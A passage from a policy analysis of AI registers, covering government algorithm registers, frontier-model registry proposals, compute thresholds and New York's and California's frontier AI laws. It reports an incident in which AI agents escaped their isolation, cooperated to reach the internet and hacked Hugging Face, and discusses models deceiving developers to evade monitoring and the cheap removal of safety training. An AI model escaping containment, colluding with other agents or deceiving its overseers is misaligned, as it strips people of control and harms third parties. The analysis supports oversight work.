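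This failure is hypothetical, and the study covered one entry in one municipality and included no welfare applicants. But the participants' jobs involve scrutinizing government, and they'd had an introduction to the system. One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". If the participants struggled to understand how a complaint would work, an applicant reading the entry alone is unlikely to do better.

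### Trust and accountability

The Dutch interior ministry lists increasing trust in government among the register's goals. Researchers can study trust with scenario-based experiments, one of the kinds of evidence reviewed in *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023). In a typical design, participants read about an invented government decision made with an algorithm. Some also learn how the algorithm works or that its details are public, and researchers compare how much each group trusts the decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), cited in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, found that such transparency affects how trustworthy people consider automated decisions.

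Experiments like these can isolate the effect of an explanation because researchers randomly assign who receives it. They are weaker evidence about registers, because everyone assigned an explanation is shown it, while most residents never open a register. Participants also lose nothing from an invented refusal.

Even a large increase in trust would not show that a register makes government more accountable, because accountability requires someone who can demand an answer and act if the answer is bad. Readers of the Avola entry might reasonably feel reassured that a human decides every case, but that reassurance would be misplaced if caseworkers rarely overruled the software. A good entry for a badly tested system should reduce people's trust in it, and a ministry that judged its register by average trust would count that as a failure.

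Government staff can also trust an algorithm too much after receiving information about it. Domagala and colleagues describe French tests of explanations for software that assesses risk in ship inspections. The amount of information could overwhelm officials so much that they blindly trusted the data scientists in charge.

### Writing for intermediaries

Few residents read registers, so several researchers think governments should write them for intermediaries who act on other people's behalf, such as auditors, regulators, ombudsmen, journalists and campaign groups. Nieuwenhuizen reached this conclusion for registers that aim at outside accountability. Rotterdam's auditors had found in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. Intermediaries can interpret an entry and sometimes have the power to act on it. For example, a Dutch municipality must cooperate with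 its ombudsman's investigations, and a journalist can compare hundreds of entries, which no single welfare applicant would do.

Intermediaries need different information from the general public and from one another. The questions participants asked about Avola show fairly concretely which fields they would use.

| Who asked | Question about Avola | Field that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society staff | Who took part in the risk assessments, and do they apply to the current version? | The assessments themselves, with dates, participants and software version |
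| Civil society staff | What do the error reports contain, and what happens afterward? | Error rates and a record of corrections |
| Civil society staff | What type of algorithm is it, and which features does it use? | A technical description |
| Ombudsman staff | Do applicants know which data the system uses? | The notice that applicants receive |
| Ombudsman staff | Which department handles information requests? | A named department and contact |

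Several of these fields would hold documents rather than short answers. Peljto and colleagues note that the Dutch standard, a shared European city standard and the German proposal all lack a field for attaching a model card. With such a field, general readers could read just the plain description, and specialists could open the attached file. Peljto and colleagues also cite a recommendation from a survey of 34 registers in the EU that organizations explain why information is missing instead of leaving a field empty. An auditor could start from an explanation such as "we have not measured errors."

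Agencies have good reasons not to publish everything. Case data are sensitive, source code explains little about a decision without those data, and preparing every document for release would be a burden. A register can still list which documents exist, with their dates and the office that holds them, so that an ombudsman or journalist knows what to request. Civil society staff in the Avola workshops thought formal information requests were too difficult for most citizens and better suited to experts like themselves.

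People affected by an algorithm need a plain explanation and a way to object when they receive a decision. Putting both in the decision letter would let a register serve experts without neglecting those people. For example, a paragraph in a letter refusing benefits would reach every affected applicant, including those who have never heard of an algorithm register.

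## The case for frontier model registries, argued from other industries

Supporters of a frontier model registry have no established one to study, so they argue from industries in which companies already register with the state, such as drugs, chemicals and securities trading. The strength of that argument depends on how closely an AI model resembles what those industries register.

### The 2023 proposal and the 2024 design

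Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that only the companies knew what they were building, and that even the companies could only guess about their competitors. Under their plan, the developer of any model slightly above GPT-4's level would give the government a confidential description of its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files. A secure office in a department such as Commerce or Energy would run the registry, and it would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services.

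Registration would bring no other duties at first. Hadfield and colleagues expected it to separate companies willing to fill in a simple form from companies that avoided it, and the latter might deserve a closer look from law enforcement. They conceded that most or all companies that complied would mean no harm. The scheme would therefore be most useful for identifying companies that had not registered, but the audits of government registers suggest that officials struggle to do this without a second source of information.

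McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the details a year later. They wanted developers to report mostly what they already knew, and left out whatever seemed likely to provoke the most resistance.

| Subject | What the developer would file | What it would not have to file |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10 percent, and the average number active in use | Exact configuration of the model's layers |
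| Training compute | Total operations, including fine-tuning, to within 10 percent | Compute spent by users after release |
| Training data | Number of tokens (words or pieces of words), to within 5 percent, and broad types such as text or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Hardware | Total capacity of the clusters, and the name of any cloud provider | Locations and detailed equipment lists |
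| Tests | Methods and results of any evaluations the developer ran | Results of any particular test |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release and what triggers a response | Direct government access to the system |

The row on tests has an obvious weakness. A developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have nothing to file, while a more careful competitor might have to file an alarming result. A registry could reduce this problem with little effort by listing the main dangers and requiring developers to write "not tested" beside any they haven't checked.

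Nearly all of this would stay confidential, and the public could look up only whether a model was registered. McKernon and colleagues reasoned that test results could guide people who want to misuse a model, and that design details could help competitors copy it. They also expected companies to oppose a private registry less, which is a political reason for confidentiality. The Dutch interviews suggested that a private file still makes people think, provided that someone with authority reads it and can send it back. Officials running this registry would have part of that authority. They could fine a developer a percentage of its annual turnover for failing to comply, but they could not refuse registration because a model seemed dangerous, since the proposal deliberately excludes licensing.

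The main pressure on developers to register would come from business customers, who would have to check that any large model they used was registered, much as banks must verify their customers' identities, and could face fines if they did not. This is a clever way to enforce registration with a small staff, because a developer without business customers loses most of its income. However, a customer can check only that an entry exists, not that it is accurate.

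### Comparisons with drugs, aircraft and pathogens

The two proposals draw on many existing registries. Companies register so that people can identify and sue them. Under the EU's REACH regulation, suppliers register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year and submit safety data. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens register what they hold and who has access to it, and officials inspect the laboratories and run background checks on key staff.

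These examples are good evidence that companies can tolerate registration, and that governments can hold sensitive filings while publishing only basic information. They are weaker evidence that registration makes a product safer. Pathogen laboratories also face inspections, and chemical suppliers need special authorization for the most worrying substances. If those industries are safer, it is hard to tell how much is due to registration and how much to these other controls. McKernon and colleagues propose starting with a registry and leaving such controls for later.

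A regulator can learn a lot from a drug's registration because the drug has a stable identity, there is a standard way to test it, and the regulator employs people to judge the results. A tablet with a given active ingredient will be the same next year. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register several strengths of the same drug together but requires a separate registration for a version that enters the body differently. AI models change much more easily. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 more than fifty models went by that name. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint that identifies one exact set of model weights, but the smallest adjustment to the weights changes it completely, so it can't show whether two versions behave alike.

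Tests for AI models exist, but there is no agreed standard for passing them. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues judged that no evaluation was good enough for a registry to require. By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic modeled its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. But an aircraft inspector knows what load a wing has to bear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed a rival plan from OpenAI, found that the measurement methods, thresholds and institutions needed to assess AI models mostly did not exist yet.

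Independent inspection of AI models is also at an early stage. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments to help build up a pool of outside evaluators. Governments would set the standards that evaluators must meet and make sure that they are paid and can get access to the models. The company also wants a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that developers can't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Aviation shows why independence matters. The FAA let companies certify some aspects of their own aircraft, and McKernon and colleagues note that investigators later found shortcomings in Boeing's certification. McKernon and colleagues concluded that a government agency should run the AI registry itself, which would also let officials build expertise.

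Company registration is the strongest comparison. A frontier developer has a legal name, an address and officers whom a regulator can call in an emergency. A government could therefore use a registry to find out who is responsible for a model long before anyone knows how to certify that the model is safe.

### Counting operations to decide what to register

New York City's task force spent months on a definition that its own members thought might include spreadsheets. Supporters of frontier registries avoid most of that argument by using a number. For most language models, training compute is approximately

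C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two stages of training. To process a token, the model performs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5×10^13). Training takes 6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13, or 3.6×10^25, operations. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but below New York's threshold of 10^26. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2×10^13) takes 1.2×10^26 operations, which is above both.

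Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward training compute. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.2×10^25, just above the EU's threshold. A registry that recorded only total size would not distinguish this model from one that used all its parameters.

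The number is more practical than a definition in words. Two engineers with the same training records should get similar totals. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, since it has to choose N and D in advance, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which is otherwise critical of compute thresholds, also points out that a legal trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

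People still disagree about what to include in the total. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. They also ask about the compute used to generate artificial training data. The later stages of training have grown too. Developers once spent about 99 percent of training compute on the main run, but by 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent. Suppose the main run takes 9.5×10^25 operations and later training accounts for 10 percent of the total, which is then about 1.06×10^26. The model crosses New York's threshold only if the later stages count. States can settle these questions, but two states could settle them differently, and companies near a threshold would have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

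Regulators have also had to add exceptions to their compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy". They set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but exclude a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. An unusually versatile model below the threshold may still count. McKernon and colleagues would register a model that met any one of four thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 training tokens, 10^12 active parameters, or 10^23 operations if the model specialized in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would meet none of them unless it specialized in such a field.

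### How capable models stay below the threshold

A threshold on training compute is useful only if compute predicts what a model can do. Developers now have several ways to weaken that connection.

One is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the trillion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them, the training takes 1.8×10^24 operations by the same formula, well below both lines. Generating the text takes about 2×10^25 more, because each token requires about two operations per active parameter. The small model therefore crosses the EU's line only if those operations count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as decoupling a deployed model's capabilities from the original training run.

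Fine-tuning a model usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Even that small amount can substantially change the model's behavior. McKernon and colleagues cite the BadLlama experiment, in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone could download. Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, which takes almost no computing. If someone merges two models that each took 6×10^25 operations to train, the merged model's compute might count as 1.2×10^26 operations or as almost none, depending on whether the rule includes the compute used to train the original two.

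Developers can also give a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem, so that it can write out a longer chain of reasoning or try many answers and pick the best. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, made this approach prominent, and other leading companies soon copied it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the smaller o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later and was probably too small to reach 10^26. They also cite a Microsoft paper that put the earlier o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. By the formula, a model of that size would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, roughly ten times as many as in the largest training set that McKernon and colleagues knew of in 2024.

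In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the emerging British rules, and found that none attached a duty to the compute a model uses after training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in a design that reasons for longer. The hundredfold gap is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the mini models are good evidence that longer reasoning can reduce the training compute a capability needs.

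*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes that any measure of a model's performance include the compute the model uses in operation. Adding this compute to the training total would work badly for a registry, because the developer can't know the figure in advance and a weak chatbot with a hundred million users would accumulate an enormous total. It would probably be more useful for developers to report test results at several levels of compute, such as one attempt at a task, a hundred attempts and a day of continuous work. Officials could then see how quickly a model's results improve as it uses more compute.

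Progress in training methods causes a slower problem. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.25×10^25 two years later. A fixed compute threshold would therefore miss more and more models with the abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold would also include more models that are no longer near the frontier.

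Governments can adjust for some of this. The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to recalibrate such thresholds over time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not. But the Commission can designate a smaller model only if someone has noticed it first.

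Distillation, fine-tuning and merging all start from an existing model. If every registry entry named the models that the new one was derived from, and developers also reported the important smaller models they had made from registered ones, officials could track a capability as it passed into models below the registration threshold. They would still miss small models built with new methods and changes that outsiders make to models with public weights.

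Ansari concludes that a compute threshold is a useful first screen but not enough on its own. This seems right. A numeric threshold specifies what must be registered far more clearly than New York's definition did, but the objection raised there about spreadsheets still applies, because a model below the threshold can do serious harm.

### What counts as a new model

Developers would spend a lot of time on paperwork if they had to file a full entry after every adjustment, and officials would stop reading the entries. But if developers never had to file again, the entry would soon be out of date.

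McKernon and colleagues borrow the idea of a product family from drug registration. A developer would file full details for the most capable version in a family and report only the names of less capable ones. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the previous best by 20 percent in size, training compute, training data or its score on a test of some dangerous ability. Any model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family. Developers would confirm or update every entry twice a year.

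The 20 percent rule needs careful wording. If a developer released four versions, each 19 percent larger than the last, the final one would be twice the size of the original without triggering a full filing. Measuring each version against the last full entry would prevent this. The rule also relies heavily on the test of dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning that adds 1 percent to the compute would not reach 20 percent on the other measures. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

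The European Commission sets a higher threshold and applies it only to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Any later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

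For a model trained with 3.6×10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is 1.2×10^25. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute would use 3.6×10^23, less than a thirtieth of that threshold. The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that thousands of businesses could adapt models without taking on a developer's duties. That is sensible for a company that teaches a model its returns policy, but the threshold is a poor way to identify someone who has removed a model's safeguards, which takes about as little computing. A registry would do better to combine a compute rule for ordinary updates with a duty to report any change that removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability, regardless of how much computing it takes.

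### When registration should begin

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model just before the public can use it. They rejected an earlier date because, during training, a developer doesn't yet know what its model can do and may still abandon it or never release it.

Their comparisons with other industries support earlier registration. A drug company registers a new drug before clinical trials begin, a pesticide maker registers before manufacturing, and the review of a nuclear plant starts at the design stage. They describe the common principle as registration before the product can harm the public. They accept that an AI model could do harm before release if its developer lost control of it during testing or a thief stole its weights, so by that principle registering at release is too late.

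The case for an earlier date has become stronger since 2024, because the leading developers now hold models more capable than the ones they have released. A developer can use such a model to speed up its own research or, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, to trade on financial markets. A list of released models would leave it out when a government would most want to know about it.

The EU already requires earlier notice in some cases. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will reach it, which may be before training ends. The Commission also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as use in a process essential to a service for customers. Ansari notes, however, that how these duties apply to internal use in practice has yet to be worked out.

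A registry could ask for different information at different times. Before training, the developer would file its name and the planned parameters, tokens and compute. The developer would add test results and security measures before its staff began using the model for real work, and the intended uses and safeguards before release. The burden would be modest if the threshold for registration stayed high. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Confidentiality would matter more than in a registry of released products, because a filing about next year's model would be very valuable to a competitor.

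Some of the rules now under discussion would not work without early notice that a model is being developed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. Officials could not apply a speed limit to a model's development if they first heard of the model at its release. Embedded evaluators might tell officials sooner, since Amodei wants evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Congress may not adopt any of these proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

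### Registering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by having the law cover companies. Their proposal concerns regulation in general, but it applies directly to the choice of what to register. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

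They compare frontier developers with banks rather than drug companies. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. An AI company can similarly make a released model more dangerous by changing it, weakening its monitoring or letting an intruder into its systems. A form about one model also doesn't naturally cover dangers that have nothing to do with any single model, such as a spy stealing a training method or hundreds of small models working together on a task that none could do alone.

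Hadfield and colleagues' own comparisons give this argument some support. They proposed a registry of models, but their examples were corporations, securities brokers, companies that handle nuclear material and laboratories that handle pathogens. In each case the state registers an organization and then asks what it does.

A company-based registry also makes it much less important to define what counts as a new model. The developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in all its systems, including unreleased ones. It would also report before a decision likely to produce a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

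A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, convincingly, that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. Their sample definition is easier to challenge. It covers research aimed at models that can "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks" with reasoning comparable to a person's, and a large technology company would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments fit that description. Accountants would then dispute definitions instead of engineers, though the outcome would matter only for companies near the $1 billion threshold.

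If a registry collected only company details, officials would know whom to call but not which models existed, which were in internal use or which had failed a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect covered companies to disclose at least some of their riskiest activities as well. They also regard a mixed design as a sensible intermediate step, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law. Registering both companies and models seems better than choosing between them. Each company would register once, then keep a list of its significant models under its own names for them, and a compute threshold would determine which models must appear.

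The hardest objection concerns companies too small to qualify. As methods improve, a firm that spends far less than $1 billion might build or adapt a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and neither a spending threshold nor a high compute threshold would cover that firm. Thresholds low enough to cover every such firm would also cover a great many harmless ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They doubt that strict controls on owning powerful models would work for long without close cooperation between countries, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from people who might misuse such models.

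## Laws that register AI developers and models, and their first filings

Several governments now require developers of advanced AI models to file information about themselves or their models. The laws and their earlier drafts show what legislators were willing to require and what they gave up. Only the filings can show whether companies answer fully, and few are available so far. New York opened its register in November 2026. California has had a disclosure law since January, but no register. The European Union and China require developers to report to regulators, which don't publish most of what they receive.

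### New York's register of developers

New York's RAISE Act requires every company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, to publish a description of each model it releases and to report serious incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also register. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars these larger companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

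The revenue test spares small firms some paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would not have to register if it kept the model for its own research and had no revenue.

Much of the form concerns ownership. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. If its parent company is publicly traded, the developer names only owners of 50 percent or more, so a subsidiary of a large technology company might list just its parent.

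A company renews its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The form covers only the company, so a developer could release three new models between renewals without updating its entry. The office that runs the register can add models to it without a new law, by using its power to ask companies for the name of every model above the threshold.

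Registered companies pay the office's running costs in pro rata shares, though the statute gives no method for calculating those shares. If the office cost $6 million a year and divided the bill equally, six companies would pay $1 million each, and five would pay $1.2 million each. Unlike city departments, each company would then have a reason to report a competitor that had failed to register.

The penalty for not registering is small. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false information stays uncorrected, plus any unpaid fee. A full year would cost $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". But the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), interprets the attorney general's much higher penalties as also covering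 a missing statement. The scope of the $1,000 penalty is somewhat unclear, because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, and the statute never defines that term.

The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found on November 12, two days after registration opened, that the portal required a login and that the state's announcement named no companies. Even a list of just the names would be useful. There are perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a journalist could spot a missing one in minutes, which nobody could do with a list of a city's software.

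### What the public and the state receive

Registration is only one of five filings under the act.

| Filing | Who must make it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | By January 1, 2027, then at least every two years | The office, which publishes a list of filers |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Anyone, apart from redactions |
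| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | The office and agencies it chooses |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | The office and agencies it chooses |

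The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Readers could find most of this in the developer's marketing. Large developers must add more useful information, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

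Neither version of the report covers the model's size, training data or training compute, all of which McKernon and colleagues wanted developers to file confidentially. New York therefore uses the number of training operations to decide which developers the law covers, but doesn't require them to report that number. A company whose model used 9×10^25 operations falls below the threshold and doesn't have to file anything, and officials have no routine way to check its figure.

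The framework is a company's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using a model internally. Another is how the company decides whether it has modified a model "substantially" enough to require a new report. McKernon and colleagues proposed a 20 percent rule for everyone, but New York lets each developer write its own rule. The trigger for a new report could therefore be any new dangerous ability at a cautious company, but only a new version number at another.

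The original bill would have required developers to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them, according to the text on the New York State Senate website. The final act requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company handles each subject. This is a weaker test, because a company can describe a process at length without committing to anything an outsider could check.

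The redaction rules are better than anything in the city registers. A developer may remove information from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell whether missing information was redacted or never provided, which was impossible with the blank fields in the federal inventory.

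The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. Members of the public can't sue under the act.

### Which incidents developers must report

New York's 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for its ordinary reports. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because no deadline applies to events outside the definition.

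Under New York's definition, a developer must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a model will help, in one of several listed ways, to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the developer must report it even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

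Under the act, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have no duty to tell New York until someone was hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of the most capable model in the United States. An earlier version of the act would probably have covered the theft. According to National Law Review, that version's reportable incidents included the theft or escape of weights, the critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorized use of a model. Each required evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, but not an injury.

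According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The governor's objection was reasonable, because "unauthorized use" could describe anyone who borrows a colleague's password. Officials could spend all their time on trivial reports, much as New York City's officials feared having to list every spreadsheet. That is a good reason to drop unauthorized use but not stolen weights, which are rare and easy to recognize.

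An incident in July 2026 showed how much a narrow definition can leave out. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. Narayan (2026) explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

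According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California officials concluded that the incident fell below the reporting threshold in the state's law, SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing an earlier, broader bill. New York might well have reached the same conclusion, since it borrowed California's definition of catastrophic risk and nobody appears to have been injured. The best argument for a report is the rule on deception. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking rather than secret cooperation between agents, but a regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived the company and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

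The incident form is short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the model was in internal use. It may send a corrected report later but doesn't have to, so a rushed account from the first three days could remain the only one. The office can close this gap because the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows it to consider further reporting duties, including information gathered after an incident.

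### Who will check the filings

New York gave the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). In September 2026 the state announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance for an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general's enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes. When reporters asked what the state would do to companies that failed to register, a spokesperson declined to give specifics (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

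A small staff is less of a handicap for this office than it was for New York City's first algorithms office, which had to deal with dozens of agencies. A few experts could read every framework and transparency report that the frontier companies publish. They would first have to find these documents, because the act doesn't require companies to send them to the office, though the office can add that requirement.

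The office must review developers' incident reports, but the act gives it no express power to inspect a model, search a company's records or interview its staff. If a company reports no incidents, officials need another source of information to verify that claim.

One possible source is a research center the state has created at Binghamton University. With $55 million in donations and state funding, it will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the center's role as checking companies' work instead of taking their word for it. The center can test a released model much as any customer would, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one, such as the model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

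Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor inside the company could compare its test records with its promises and look for unreported incidents. The city and federal registers mostly lacked this kind of check, and it is probably the most valuable difference between the three state laws. The audits' value will depend on how much access auditors get and who chooses them. A compliance audit also measures a company against its own framework, so a company that promises little could pass easily.

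The federal government may try to block these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy, and a White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. New York's act already lets the office accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of state ones, as long as the state gets a copy at the same time.

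### California's first year

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as the New York act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so it offers an early look at what New York might receive. Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California keeps no register of developers, so outsiders have to work out which companies the law covers. The state still has to settle this too as it carries out the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

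The most detailed public dispute over compliance concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a framework promising to assess each new model for four dangers: offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It promised to assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no risk tiers in the documents that accompanied OpenAI's next three releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra in September. It accused the company of breaking the law at least three times, according to Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

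OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for hacking. The company described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. This answer is reasonable for hacking, since the public received a rating and only the label differed. It is much less convincing for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the older policy includes no assessment of that danger.

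The accusation rests on a watchdog's reading of the law, which no court has confirmed. Even so, it shows a weakness in letting companies design their own forms. OpenAI chose the categories, promised to fill them in and then left them blank. If regulators punish this severely, every developer will be safest promising less next time, but if they ignore it, the promises will mean very little. A state could avoid this choice by setting a minimum list of risks that every developer must rate, with "not assessed" as a permitted answer.

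Publication let a small nonprofit find the gap without a subpoena or an inside source, because both the promise and the results were on OpenAI's website. The nonprofit could not have done the same for incident reports or summaries of internal risks, which California also treats as confidential.

Employees are the people most likely to notice a false confidential filing. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group. The final law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who sees that a report is wrong may have to rely on other laws. The early version of the New York act that National Law Review summarized barred retaliation against employees who disclosed dangers, but the final text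 has no such section.

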